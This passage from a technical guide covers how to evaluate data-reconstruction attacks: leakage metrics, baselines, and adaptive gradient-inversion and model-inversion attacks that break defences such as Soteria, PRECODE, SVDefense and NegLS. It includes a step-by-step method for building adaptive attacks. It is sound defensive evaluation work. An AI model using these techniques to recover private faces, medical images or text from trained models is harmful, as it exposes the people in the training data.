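Stronger adversarial training seems to halve the leakage when it is measured with the standard evaluator model, but to double it when measured with the other one. Smith and colleagues conclude that standard attack accuracy understates leakage when the classifier under attack relies on visible features. The fall in the undefended model's score is consistent with the false positives that Ho and colleagues found, but on a second dataset, CelebA, the score rose from 0.459 to 0.518.

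Some of the rise from 0.430 to 0.901 in the third column could also come from quirks shared by the classifier under attack and the evaluator model. Both had undergone adversarial training, and Ho and colleagues found that errors transfer between similarly trained networks. By FaceNet's measure, images from the weaker adversarial training are closer to the real person than those from the undefended model, but images from the stronger training are slightly further away. Smith and colleagues treat neither evaluator model as the truth. People, or a multimodal judge, could settle the matter by scoring the same images.

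An evaluator should therefore score saved reconstructions with at least two evaluator models trained in different ways, and have people or a multimodal model judge a sample. The evaluator should also report each evaluator model's accuracy on real held-out images and how often it accepts photographs of strangers. These checks address only the scoring, so they won't catch a poorly tuned attack, which Smith and colleagues show can also understate leakage.

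### Measuring a whole set of reconstructions

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two sets of images without pairing them up. A standard network, InceptionV3, turns every image into a list of features. The measure then summarises the features of each set by their mean ν and covariance matrix Σ:

FID = ‖ν_tar − ν_rec‖² + tr(Σ_tar + Σ_rec − 2(Σ_tar^½ Σ_rec Σ_tar^½)^½).

Here "tar" marks the target records, "rec" marks the reconstructions, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. A low FID means that the reconstructions are similar to the training data as a group. A generator that has never had access to the model could also get a low FID by producing realistic faces of strangers, so FID alone can't show that any record leaked.

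To capture precision and diversity, Wen and colleagues pair each reconstruction xᵢ in the set R with its nearest target record f(xᵢ) in the set T, and compute

distance = (1/|R|) Σ d(xᵢ, f(xᵢ)) and coverage = |f(R)| / |T|.

The function d can be MSE or another measure for comparing pairs of records, and f(R) is the set of target records that are the nearest match of at least one reconstruction. If there are four target records and the attack returns four perfect copies of the first, the distance is 0, as it would be if the attack had recovered all four, but the coverage is only 1/4.

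Coverage alone can also mislead, because the nearest match may still be a poor one. With 1,000 training faces, one early attack reached 100 percent coverage although its images averaged only 8.0 decibels. Wen and colleagues look for the nearest match within the same class, so any output in a class with only one record covers that record. An evaluator can avoid this by counting a record as covered only if a reconstruction falls within a set distance of it.

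Measures for sets of records and measures for single records can rank attacks in opposite orders. Wen and colleagues compared two attacks on the classifier trained on 20,000 faces. DeepInversion uses the batch-normalisation statistics stored in the model, while Inv-Alignment trains a second network to turn the model's outputs back into images.

| Measure | DeepInversion | Inv-Alignment | Closer to the data |
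|---|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is closer) | 234.7 | 357.9 | DeepInversion |
| SSIM (higher is closer) | 0.153 | 0.328 | Inv-Alignment |
| PSNR (higher is closer) | 11.3 | 14.3 | Inv-Alignment |
| MSE (lower is closer) | 0.077 | 0.039 | Inv-Alignment |
| Coverage, matched by MSE | 15.7% | 8.0% | DeepInversion |

Judging by eye, Wen and colleagues preferred Inv-Alignment, whose images clearly show faces. But those faces were the nearest match for only 8 percent of the records, so many of the faces may be variations on a few typical ones. An evaluator would rate Inv-Alignment as the greater danger if the concern is whether any recognisable content escapes, but might not if the concern is how many people are affected.

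FID can also improve as individual records become harder to recover. When Wen and colleagues enlarged the training set from 1,000 to 20,000 faces, the FID of Revealer, an attack with a generator, improved from 116.7 to 93.0. They also showed GPT-4o, another multimodal model, the same 1,000 target faces with reconstructions from models trained on datasets of six sizes. It chose the reconstruction from the smallest dataset as the closest match for 349 faces, more than for any other size, and the one from the largest for only 54. With more data, the attack seems to learn more about what faces look like in general but less about any particular face.

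### Text and tables

For attacks that recover text, the strictest measure is exact match, the share of passages that an attack reproduces without error. Token accuracy is the share of tokens that are correct, and reports have to state whether a token must also be in the right position. BLEU measures the share of short word sequences in the reconstruction that also occur in the original, with a penalty for short outputs. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, allowing gaps. Semantic similarity compares numerical representations of the two texts' meaning.

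All of these metrics can give a high score when the sensitive part is wrong and a low score when it is right, just as PSNR can for an image of a licence plate. For example, if the original is "the patient takes insulin for diabetes", the reconstruction "the patient takes aspirin for headaches" gets four of the six words right but discloses nothing true about the treatment. The fragment "insulin diabetes" contains two of the six words but reveals the diagnosis. An evaluator should therefore mark names, numbers and other sensitive items in advance and count how many of them the attack recovers.

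High similarity does not imply that an attack recovered the wording. Wen and colleagues ran Vec2Text, which reconstructs a text from its numerical representation, on models trained with 1,000 news items. The average similarity was 0.66, but ROUGE-L and BLEU, which measure shared wording, were 0.20 and 0.04. For film reviews, the similarity was 0.53 with 1,000 training texts and 0.47 with 20,000, while BLEU was about 0.01 in both cases. Even unrelated film reviews are somewhat similar, so the 0.47 is hard to interpret without knowing what they would score.

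Fields in a table have different scales, so a single average error would give income in dollars more weight than age in years. Evaluators should set a tolerance for each field and report the share of fields recovered within it, along with the share of complete records recovered exactly. A false record is much harder to notice than a distorted photograph, because an invented person aged 43 with an income of $51,000 looks as plausible as a real one. The number of false records therefore matters as much as the number of correct ones.

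### When a match is evidence of leakage

Only an improvement over the prior-only baseline counts as leakage, so the evaluator should compute every measure for that baseline too, giving it the same generator, labels and number of attempts as the attack.

*Data Reconstruction* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) points out a flaw in one formal version of this comparison, which measures the attacker against the best fixed guess. Suppose each image in a dataset is the *Mona Lisa* with probability one half, and otherwise a photograph of a random citizen. Someone who always guesses the *Mona Lisa* will almost certainly match an image in any large dataset. Because this baseline succeeds nearly 100 percent of the time, even an attack that recovers a citizen's private photograph cannot do noticeably better.

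Their solution is to use the attacker as its own baseline. Let S be the real training set, T a fresh dataset from the same source, and z the output of the attack on a system trained with S. The system resists reconstruction if, for every attacker,

Pr[z matches S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[z matches T] + δ,

where small values of ε and δ allow the attacker only a small advantage. The *Mona Lisa* matches both datasets, so recovering it counts for nothing. The citizen's photograph matches S and almost never T, so recovering it counts as leakage.

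An evaluator can approximate this test by holding back part of the data from training. If 30 of 100 reconstructions match a training record, and 28 of the same 100 match a record in an equally large held-out set, then nearly all the matches reflect general features of such data.

How an evaluator selects outputs can also create false matches. If each guess has a 1 percent chance of matching a record by luck, the chance that at least one of 100 independent guesses matches is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Wen and colleagues therefore require the final set of reconstructions to be the same size as the target dataset. An attacker may generate more and discard some, but may not use information about the targets to decide which to keep. For example, the attacker may keep the guess whose gradient fits best, but not the one closest to the true image. Their comparison with GPT-4o kept the results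 with the highest PSNR against the targets, so it shows how good the best matches were, but not whether an attacker could have found them.

Sometimes an evaluator has a single model and a single training set, with no way to draw a fresh dataset. For this case, Cohen and colleagues propose a criterion based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. A record counts as extracted from a model if a short program can produce an acceptable copy with the model's help, while any program that does so without the model must be much longer. They define the quality of the extraction as

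1 − (length of the attack program) / (length of the shortest program that works without the model).

If the attack takes 2,000 bytes of code and no program under 50,000 bytes can produce the image without the model, the quality is 1 − 2,000/50,000 = 0.96. This criterion rules out two kinds of false success. An attack that contains the record in its own code is at least as long as the shortest program that works without the model, so its quality is zero or less. Recovering a text that repeats "34" a thousand times doesn't show that a model leaked it, because a one-line program can print it.

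Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so Cohen and colleagues suggest compressing the record with several standard tools, such as zlib, and checking that every result is much longer than the attack program. This can support a claim of extraction but not prove it, because a string that no standard tool can compress may still have a short description. The test has another problem when the attack program includes an image generator, because the generator's millions of parameters may make the program longer than any single photograph. A fair comparison would make the generator available to both programs.

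A genuine match can also be of little use to an attacker who does not know which outputs are correct. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack in which an altering server checks its own results. Like the brightness attack described earlier, the attack subtracts gradients to isolate the records in the interval between two neurons' cutoffs. In earlier attacks of this kind, the server could not tell whether an interval held one record or several.

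The new attack measures each interval again in the next round, after the server has changed the weights of a later layer. Take the records (0.2, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.4). If the interval holds only the first record, the two rounds might return 0.5 × (0.2, 0.8) = (0.1, 0.4) and 0.3 × (0.2, 0.8) = (0.06, 0.24), which point in the same direction. If it holds both, the new weights change the proportions of the mixture. With factors of 0.5 and 0.5 in the first round and 0.3 and 0.6 in the second, the results are (0.4, 0.6) and (0.42, 0.48), which point in different directions, so the server divides the interval further. Diana and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the data and the loss, a mixture passes their full version of this test with probability zero.

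Diana and colleagues tested their new attack on a participant with 2,048 income records. It recovered all of them within 11 rounds, confirmed them in round 12 and never returned a false record. An earlier attack with an ideal setting needed 20 rounds. After four rounds, the earlier attack had about 1,000 correct records and about 430 false ones, and the attacker could not tell them apart. Between rounds 2 and 8, the earlier attack had more correct records than the new one, so an evaluator who counted only correct records would have rated it more dangerous. Diana and colleagues assume that participants load the server's weights without checking them, and they tested only fully connected networks.

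### A minimum set of measures

For every type of data, an evaluation needs at least one measure of how close the reconstruction is to the original, one of how much sensitive content was recovered, and one of how much of the data was recovered overall. The table suggests a minimum set of measures for each data type.

| Data | Closeness | Sensitive content | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| General photographs | PSNR and LPIPS | Recognition by people or a multimodal model | Coverage within a set distance |
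| Faces from model inversion | Feature distance from a face network not trained on the private data | Attack accuracy from two differently trained evaluator models, and human or multimodal judgement of a sample | Share of identities recovered |
| Medical images | PSNR and LPIPS | Re-identification by patient-matching software, and findings visible to a specialist | Share of patients with at least one match |
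| Text | Exact match and ROUGE-L | Share of marked names, numbers and other sensitive items recovered | Share of documents with at least one recovered item |
| Tables | Share of fields within tolerance | Correct values in fields marked as sensitive | Numbers of correct and false records |

For images, the report can also include FID, but FID can't replace any of these measures. For every measure, the report should give the prior-only baseline, the result against held-out records, the number of outputs and the rule for selecting them. It should also show how the scores are distributed, because an average can hide the most exposed records.

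The evaluator has to fix the thresholds before running the attack. The six hospitals in the earlier example could compare X-rays of different patients and choose a distance that fewer than one pair in 1,000 falls within. If a reconstruction is closer than that to one patient's X-ray, the match is unlikely to be due only to the similarity of all chest X-rays, provided the hospitals allow for the number of comparisons they make.

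## Testing defences that alter the shared gradients

A participant in federated learning can defend its training data by altering its gradient before sending it. Most published defences of this kind stopped the attacks that existed at the time, then failed when someone adapted an attack to them. An evaluator tests such a defence by working out what information about the data remains in the altered gradient, then building an attack that uses it.

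### What each defence hides

Adding noise changes every entry of the gradient by a random amount, usually drawn from a Gaussian or Laplace distribution. Two records are then hard to tell apart if the distance between their gradients is small compared with the noise in a single entry.

Clipping hides only the gradient's length, so without noise it does not protect against the division attack. Clipping weights and biases separately hardly helps. In the earlier example, halving only the row gradient turns the quotient from (0.2, 0.8) into (0.1, 0.4), which is the same picture at half the brightness. The cosine attack does not use the gradient's length. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) add in *CENSOR* that an attacker can estimate the clipping limit from the lengths of the gradients it receives.

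Pruning sets the smallest gradient entries to zero. The remaining entries are exact, and the attacker can tell from the zeros which ones are missing. Dual gradient pruning (DGP) also removes some of the largest entries.

Soteria prunes the gradient of a single layer and leaves the other layers' gradients unchanged. It prunes the entries whose removal should most distort a reconstruction.

Automatic Transformation Search (ATS) alters the images instead. The participant trains on heavily transformed copies, using sequences of about three to six transformations that made trained networks hard to attack without much loss of accuracy.

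PRECODE inserts a random step between two layers of the network. This step encodes the features as a probability distribution, draws a sample and decodes it. The gradient then depends on this random sample, which the server never receives.

### The optimal attacker

Balunović and colleagues describe a defence by p(g|x), the probability that a participant with record x sends the gradient g. The attacker also has a prior p(x), which states how likely each record is before the attacker sees anything. The attacker receives g, returns a guess x₀, and succeeds if the true record lies within a distance r of the guess. The chance of success is the integral of p(x|g) over all records x within r of x₀. By Bayes' rule,

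p(x|g) = p(g|x) p(x) / p(g).

The denominator is the same for every guess, so the attacker can ignore it. As r shrinks, the best guess becomes the record that maximises p(g|x) p(x). Taking logarithms doesn't move the maximum, so the attacker can maximise

log p(g|x) + log p(x).

The defence determines the first term, and the data determine the second. For a larger r, Balunović and colleagues approximate the integral by averaging this sum over random points around the guess. The attacker then improves the guess step by step, as in ordinary gradient matching.

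Earlier attacks are special cases that assume a particular defence, whether or not the participant uses it. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ,

log p(g|x) = constant − ‖g − ∇L(x)‖² / (2σ²).

If all images are equally likely, maximising this gives the original Euclidean attack. GradInversion, a later attack, keeps the same first term but uses a more detailed prior. The cosine attack corresponds to a different distribution, which requires gradients of bounded length, such as clipped gradients. None of these attacks has the right first term for a defence that prunes gradients.

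Suppose a defence sets half the entries to zero at random and then adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1. One entry arrives as 0.05, while the attacker's current guess would have produced 1. The Euclidean attack charges the guess 0.95²/0.02 ≈ 45 for this entry, although the guess may be perfect and the defence may simply have removed the true value. The matched attack allows for both possibilities:

log[½ exp(−0.05²/0.02) + ½ exp(−0.95²/0.02)] ≈ −0.8.

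The charge falls from 45 to 0.8, so the removed entries no longer pull the search away from the true record.

Balunović and colleagues tested this defence on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, using a small convolutional network and batches of one image. The table gives the average score in decibels over 100 images, before training and after 500 steps.

| Defence | Training step | Matched attack | Squared distance | Cosine |
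|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0 | 21.86 | 21.81 | 21.53 |
| Gaussian noise | 500 | 17.94 | 18.64 | 18.34 |
| Pruning and Gaussian noise | 0 | 20.73 | 16.60 | 18.73 |
| Pruning and Gaussian noise | 500 | 18.67 | 15.61 | 16.74 |

At step 0, pruning appears to add about 5 decibels of protection on top of the noise when tested with the squared-distance attack, but only about 1 decibel when tested with the matched attack. At step 500, pruning shows no benefit under the matched attack.

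For Gaussian noise alone, the matched and squared-distance attacks are the same up to a constant factor, yet their scores differ by 0.7 decibels at step 500. Differences of that size may therefore come from tuning or chance. The researchers had found the attacks very sensitive to their settings and searched 480 to 540 combinations of settings for each attack.

### How Soteria, ATS and PRECODE failed

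All three defences had resisted existing attacks in their designers' tests. In 2021, Balunović and colleagues broke each of them on CIFAR-10, again with small networks and batches of one.

One attack on Soteria ignored the defended layer and matched only the gradients of the other layers. The defended layer held about 80 percent of the network's weights, but the other layers' gradients were enough for almost perfect reconstructions early in training. An attacker who doesn't know which layer Soteria protects can repeat the attack, leaving out a different layer each time.

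The designers of ATS chose transformations that protected trained networks. When the existing cosine attack was run in the first training steps instead, it recovered large parts of the images despite the transformations, because the gradients of a randomly initialised network are easier to invert whatever the input.

PRECODE failed on a network of five fully connected layers, where the random step sits just before the last layer. The random draw changes the first layer's δ values, but division cancels them regardless of their values. The reconstructions scored above 150 decibels. With pixel values from 0 to 1, that means a mean squared error below 10⁻¹⁵, so the reconstructions were practically exact copies.

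These tests provide little evidence about large modern networks, where attacks often fail even without a defence. But they refute the claim that the three defences protect the data in settings where attacks work.

### Testing throughout training

Soteria and ATS both leaked less as training went on, and Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern without any defence. They ran five attacks on a participant training on one image at a time, over the first five epochs (passes through the data). Four produced recognisable images only at the start. The fifth kept producing clear images, but of typical members of the class rather than the participant's own images.

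Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, explain why early training rounds are harder to protect. Gradients start large and shrink as the model improves, so a fixed amount of noise distorts them least at the beginning. A developer who sets the noise level by testing a trained model may choose far too little for the first round.

Testing only the early rounds would also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues concluded that most of the danger is in those rounds, so their defence, CENSOR, is active only in the first few epochs. It generates about 20 random directions perpendicular to the gradient and replaces the gradient with the one that lowers the loss most. In *SVDefense*, Luo, Yau and Song (2025) waited until CENSOR had switched off before attacking, and their attack did much better.

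An evaluator should run attacks at initialisation, at several points in the first epochs, after every change in the defence's settings and at the end of training, and report the highest leakage found. The late tests should include records that the model still classifies badly, because these can produce large gradients even when the average gradient is small. In federated learning, such records may belong to a participant who has just joined.

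### Adaptive tests since 2021

Luo and colleagues tested five defences on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, first with the standard cosine attack and then with a version adapted to each defence. They assumed a server that follows the protocol and knows the defence.

| Defence | How they adapted the attack | Standard attack (dB) | Adaptive attack (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRECODE | Search for the random draw together with the image | 3.6 | 57.4 |
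| CENSOR | Attack after the defence switches off | 8.2 | 16.4 |
| DGP | Prune the guess's gradient in the same way | 9.7 | 35.6 |
| Soteria | Prune the guess's gradient in the same way | 10.8 | 38.7 |
| Pruning of 90% | Prune the guess's gradient in the same way | 12.9 | 36.1 |

Of the five defences, PRECODE looked safest under the standard attack but leaked the most under the adaptive one, so a developer who relied on the standard scores would have chosen the worst defence.

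The changes to the attack were small. For the three pruning defences, the server reads the positions of the zeros from the gradient it received and sets the same entries to zero in the gradient of its guess before comparing the two gradients. For PRECODE, it searches for the unknown random numbers along with the pixels.

Luo and colleagues concluded that a defence should change every entry irreversibly. Their defence, SVDefense, treats each layer's gradient as a matrix and uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to write it as a sum of simpler matrices, ordered by size. The participant sends only the largest terms. Against the cosine attack on CIFAR-10, this reduced the score from 23.9 to 12.5 decibels.

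Luo and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack on SVDefense. They assumed an attacker who has images from the same distribution as the private data, computes gradients from them, applies SVDefense to those gradients and trains a network to reconstruct the images from the result. The attack reached 14.3 decibels against SVDefense and 15.9 against Gaussian noise. Luo and colleagues consider this attacker unrealistically strong, but public image collections often resemble private data.

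A more direct adaptation, which follows from the algebra, is to reproduce the truncation instead of reversing it. SVDefense sends the server the directions it kept, so an attacking server can project its guess's gradient onto the same directions before comparing it with the shared gradient, just as it would apply a pruning mask. The learned attack doesn't explicitly use these directions, so its result doesn't settle how strong SVDefense is.

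Truncation can also leave a gradient unchanged. For a single record, every row of a fully connected layer's gradient is a multiple of the layer's input. With the input (0.2, 0.8) and δ values of 0.5 and 0.3, the rows are (0.1, 0.4) and (0.06, 0.24). Such a matrix is a sum with only one term, and SVDefense always keeps at least one term. If the network begins with a fully connected layer, the server could therefore recover the record except for its brightness. This doesn't work on the networks Luo and colleagues used, which apply the first layer at many positions.

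### Language models

Text is harder to reconstruct by gradual adjustment because one word can't be changed into another in small steps. Attackers instead adjust embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent tokens, and then look up the nearest tokens. This often recovers the right words in the wrong order.

In some language models, training the embedding table produces a non-zero gradient only in the rows for tokens in the batch, so the server can list those tokens without any search. Freezing the table is a simple defence, because the participant then sends no gradient for it. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training to prevent overfitting, also disturbs the gradient. Most earlier attacks on text assumed a trainable table, no dropout and known text lengths, so they had not been tested against either measure.

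*Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (Feng, Chegne and colleagues, 2024) presents GRAB, an adaptive attack designed for these conditions. GRAB searches for the dropout pattern together with the embeddings, much as the attack on PRECODE searches for the random draw. It then orders the recovered tokens with a beam search, which builds the text position by position and keeps only the most promising orders. It uses padding tokens to work out the length of each text.

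In the easier benchmark settings, GRAB recovered up to 92.9 percent of the training text. With frozen embeddings and active dropout, its recovery rate was up to 48.5 percentage points higher than LAMP's, the best earlier attack. Feng and colleagues also report that GRAB withstands gradient noise and pruning. They attacked BERT and RoBERTa, which are far smaller than current commercial models. Even so, the experiments show that tests with older attacks are not enough to establish that dropout or frozen embeddings protect training data.

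### Selective encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a server add up encrypted gradients without decrypting them, but it can increase communication by a factor of 10 to 100. Gu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Selective Encryption Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*, examined whether participants can encrypt only some of the gradient entries. Unlike pruning, encryption can hide the largest entries from the attacker while still letting the server use them for training.

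Gu and colleagues tested the method against an attacker who recognises the encrypted entries, skips them and matches the rest. The attacker also knew the label, and each batch held one record. The table gives the smallest share of entries that participants had to encrypt for the attack to fail. For images, failure meant a perceptual distance (LPIPS) of at least 0.3. For text, it meant a score of at most 0.2 on ROUGE-1, which measures shared words regardless of order.

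| Attack and model | Largest gradients encrypted | Most sensitive entries encrypted | Largest model weights encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine attack, LeNet, images | 20% | 30% | Never sufficient |
| LAMP, BERT, text | 40% | Never sufficient | Never sufficient |
| LAMP, GPT-2, text | 10% | Never sufficient | Never sufficient |
| DAGER, GPT-2, text | 1% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

"Sensitive" entries are those that change most when the input changes. "Never" applies only to the range of shares tested. The text comes from CoLA, a collection of sentences for judging grammar. DAGER is an analytical attack that relies on the gradients of a few attention layers, the parts of a language model that relate tokens to one another.

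A developer who tested only against DAGER would encrypt the gradients for the largest 0.2 percent of weights and remain exposed to LAMP. Encrypting all attention layers, about 23 percent of GPT-2's entries, stops DAGER completely, but LAMP still reached a ROUGE-1 score of 0.71. Encrypting the largest gradients was the most reliable choice overall, but the tests used only ten images, and only five sentences per dataset for LAMP and ten for DAGER. Encrypting a share of the entries that protects five sentences on average may not protect other sentences.

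Gu and colleagues also derive a minimum distance between the attacker's guess and the true record. The derivation assumes that the guess's gradient still differs from the true gradient on the encrypted entries. If the attacker finds the true record using the visible entries, the encrypted entries match as well, and the minimum distance is zero. The evidence for selective encryption therefore comes from the experiments.

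### Defences proposed in November 2026

Ren and Zhang propose NODE, which adds a random vector perpendicular to the true gradient. They scale the vector so that the cosine between the true gradient and the shared gradient has a fixed value, such as 0.2. Training still reduces the loss on average because the shared gradient includes the true one.

NODE and several older defences were tested against five existing attacks, using a ResNet-18 with an activation function that makes leakage more likely. On CIFAR-10, pruning 90 percent of the gradient reduced the structural similarity (SSIM) between the reconstructed and original images to 0.04 under the cosine attack, but only to 0.85 under CI-Net, which generates its guesses with a neural network. Without any defence, the SSIM under CI-Net was 0.99. NODE reduced it to 0.24 with a cosine of 0.2 and to 0.08 with a cosine of 0.1. On chest X-rays,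 the SSIM with Soteria was 0.04 under the cosine attack and 0.96 under CI-Net. Both older defences would have seemed effective if only the cosine attack had been run.

All five attacks predate NODE, so these results are not an adaptive test of it. An attacker who knows NODE also knows that when the cosine between the true and sent gradients is 0.2, the true gradient is always one fifth as long as the one sent. If the server receives a gradient of length 10, it can reject any guess whose gradient doesn't have length 2 and a cosine of exactly 0.2 with what it received. These two conditions can't determine thousands of pixels, but an attacker can use them to confirm or exclude a candidate image.

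The same fact undermines Ren and Zhang's claim that NODE offers the same differential privacy as DP-SGD. If adding one record changes the length of the true gradient, it also changes the length of the gradient sent, by a known factor and without any randomness. The outputs with and without that record can then never be the same, whereas differential privacy requires any output to be nearly as likely in both cases. Ren and Zhang's separate safety bound applies to an attacker who looks for a record whose gradient equals the altered one, but the adaptive attacks on pruning succeeded because they didn't look for such a match.

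Ren and Zhang also report an error in CENSOR. Its replacement gradient was not perpendicular to the true one, and with this corrected, training may fail. They prove that a step perpendicular to the gradient can never reduce a convex loss. CENSOR's published balance of privacy and accuracy may therefore depend on the error.

The second proposal, HyperFL++, changes what participants share. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*. Each participant has a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. The participant sends the server only the hypernetwork's parameters and keeps its final classification layer and an input vector private. The researchers ran the standard cosine attack on 50 images per dataset, with one image per batch. On CIFAR-10, the attack's reconstructions scored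 8.3 decibels against HyperFL++ and 16.2 against ordinary federated averaging.

Guo, Huang and colleagues argue that inversion is infeasible because the server lacks the private parts and cannot compute the gradient of a guess, but they didn't test this with an adaptive attack. An attacker could search for the image, the 128-entry private vector and the classification layer together, as others did for PRECODE's random draw and for dropout patterns. This search has more unknowns than those did, so it may well fail, but the argument alone doesn't show that it would.

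### Building an adaptive attack

The successful attacks suggest a procedure that an evaluator can follow for a new defence.

1. Write down exactly what the server receives as a function of the record, the model and the defence's random draws. If the defence has public code, check that the code does what the description promises.
2. Look for anything that the defence leaves exact, such as an untouched layer, a ratio, a length or a direction. Try division before any search.
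3. Apply the defence to the guess's gradient before comparing it with the received one. This means using the same mask for pruning, the same limit for clipping and the same directions for truncation.
4. Deal with the randomness. If a few random numbers affect the whole gradient, search for them together with the record. If every entry has its own noise, use the noise's log-probability as the first term of the objective.
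5. Add the best available prior, such as an image generator or a network trained on defended gradients of similar data.
6. Combine all updates that contain the same record, and repeat the attack at different stages of training.

The six hospitals in the earlier example clip each update and add Gaussian noise. Let gₜ be the update that the contractor receives from one hospital in round t, and uₜ(x) the update that a guessed set of X-rays x would have produced. The matched attack minimises

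Σₜ ‖gₜ − clip(uₜ(x))‖² / (2σ²) − log p(x),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each entry and the sum runs over the rounds in which the hospital used those X-rays. If it used them in 100 rounds and the model hardly changed in between, combining the updates has the same effect as dividing the noise by 10. A test of a single update would miss this.

### Recognising a badly tuned attack

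Unlike a real attacker, the evaluator has the true record and can check whether it scores better on the attack's objective than the reconstruction does. If it does, the search has missed a better solution. The gradient may still contain the information, so the evaluator should try other step sizes, more steps and more random starts. If a false reconstruction scores as well as the true record, further searching won't help. Either the objective or the prior is too weak, or the defence has removed the information.

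The next check is to weaken the defence in stages until it has no effect. Leakage should rise towards the undefended level, and the attack should succeed once the defence has no effect. Added noise can't give an attacker information, so a higher score with more noise suggests a fault in the attack or the measure. In Ren and Zhang's ImageNet results, for example, the original Euclidean attack reached an SSIM of 0.11 without a defence and 0.17 with noise. Its low scores against other defences in the same experiment are therefore weak evidence of protection.

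Other warning signs are results that vary widely between random starts, an objective that is still improving when the attack stops, and an attack that does worse when it is given the pruning mask. Attack settings that worked without the defence may be wrong with it, because the defence changes the size of the gradients and the shape of the objective. Each combination of attack and defence therefore needs its own search over settings, on images that the evaluator doesn't use for the final scores.

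## Testing defences that regularise the model

A regularisation defence works during training, so an attacker who obtains the finished model has no noise to average out or pruning mask to copy. The attacker must instead adapt mostly by changing how the attack searches for reconstructions. Researchers have usually tested these defences with model inversion against face classifiers, where even the step size of the search can determine whether a defence looks strong.

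### How model inversion searches for a face

The attacker uses an image generator G, a network that turns a list of numbers z (the latent vector) into an image. The classifier under attack, T, gives each image one score per person. To reconstruct person c, the attacker solves

minimise over z: L(T(G(z)), c),

where L is a loss that falls as T becomes more confident that the image shows c. At each step, the attacker generates an image, passes it to the classifier, computes how the loss changes with z, and moves z a little in the direction that lowers it.

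The usual test is the Plug-and-Play Attack (PPA). It samples latent vectors, adjusts them for 50 steps and then selects the final images. Its generator, StyleGAN-2, was trained on photographs of people who do not appear in the private datasets.

The choice of loss affects how far the search gets. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, is −log p, where p is the probability that T assigns to person c. Its gradient with respect to T's raw score for c is p − 1. At p = 0.5 the gradient is −0.5, but at p = 0.99 it is only −0.01, so the search can stall while the face is still a poor likeness. PPA uses the Poincaré loss to avoid this.

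### What the defences change in training

MID, BiDO and TL-DMI aim to reduce the private information in the model. MID (Mutual Information Defense) adds a layer near the output and penalises an estimate of how much that layer's features reveal about the input image. BiDO (Bilateral Dependency Optimization) trains with

ordinary loss + λₓ Σ HSIC(X, Zⱼ) − λᵧ Σ HSIC(Zⱼ, Y),

where HSIC is a measure of statistical dependence, X stands for the images, Y for the labels and Zⱼ for the features after block j of the network. The λₓ term penalises features that depend on the image, and the λᵧ term rewards features that depend on the label. TL-DMI, a transfer-learning defence, starts from a model trained on public images and freezes its early layers, so that only the later layers learn from the private data.

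Negative label smoothing (NegLS) and Trap-MID interfere with the attacker's search. An ordinary training label is 1 for the correct person and 0 for everyone else. Label smoothing with strength α changes these values to

1 − α + α/C for the correct person and α/C for each of the others,

where C is the number of people. NegLS uses a negative α. With α = −0.05 and 530 people, the label for the correct person is about 1.05. No probability can reach 1.05, so training keeps pushing the model towards overconfidence, which distorts the scores that the attack follows. Trap-MID trains the model to recognise a hidden trigger pattern for each person and to assign any image containing it to that person. A search for high confidence may then find the trigger instead of the face.

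### Changing the loss and the step size

Smith and colleagues tested whether such defences survive two simple changes to PPA. They replaced its loss with cross-entropy, using either ordinary or negatively smoothed labels (α = −0.05), and raised the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.05. With smoothed labels, the gradient for the target's score is still about −0.05 when the classifier is fully confident, so the search doesn't stall. The generator and the trained classifiers stayed the same.

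They ran three attacks, the standard one and both adapted versions, on 13 kinds of model. They did this with two datasets (530 people in FaceScrub and 1,000 in CelebA) and two architectures (ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169), which makes 156 combinations. Besides the defences above, the 13 include RoLSS, which removes a shortcut connection near the end of the network, RoLSS-SSF, which only weakens it, and MIDRE, which erases random parts of the training images. MixUp, which trains on blends of two images, and adversarial training are common techniques developers use for other purposes. AT-AT is an experimental method described below. The table gives attack accuracy on ResNet-152, and "Strongest" means the highest accuracy among the three attacks.

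| Model | FaceScrub, standard | FaceScrub, strongest | CelebA, standard | CelebA, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.823 | 0.969 | 0.459 | 0.695 |
| MID | 0.391 | 0.590 | 0.474 | 0.781 |
| BiDO | 0.754 | 0.876 | 0.362 | 0.521 |
| TL-DMI | 0.151 | 0.459 | 0.281 | 0.513 |
| NegLS | 0.105 | 0.692 | 0.340 | 0.359 |
| Trap-MID | 0.401 | 0.873 | 0.092 | 0.302 |
| RoLSS | 0.474 | 0.631 | 0.046 | 0.072 |
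| RoLSS-SSF | 0.343 | 0.492 | 0.039 | 0.045 |
| MIDRE | 0.456 | 0.704 | 0.167 | 0.258 |
| MixUp | 0.488 | 0.906 | 0.256 | 0.668 |
| Adversarial training, weaker | 0.676 | 0.842 | 0.415 | 0.569 |
| Adversarial training, stronger | 0.430 | 0.632 | 0.266 | 0.364 |
| AT-AT | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.049 | 0.055 |

An adapted attack did better than the standard one in 25 of the 26 cases. On FaceScrub, adapting the attack raised its accuracy against NegLS from 0.105 to 0.692, the largest increase, and against Trap-MID from 0.401 to 0.873. Attack accuracy can mislead, but other measures also show that the adapted attack was stronger against NegLS. The score with the adversarially trained evaluator model rose from 0.069 to 0.476, and the FaceNet distance to real photographs of the target fell from 1.217 to 0.796.

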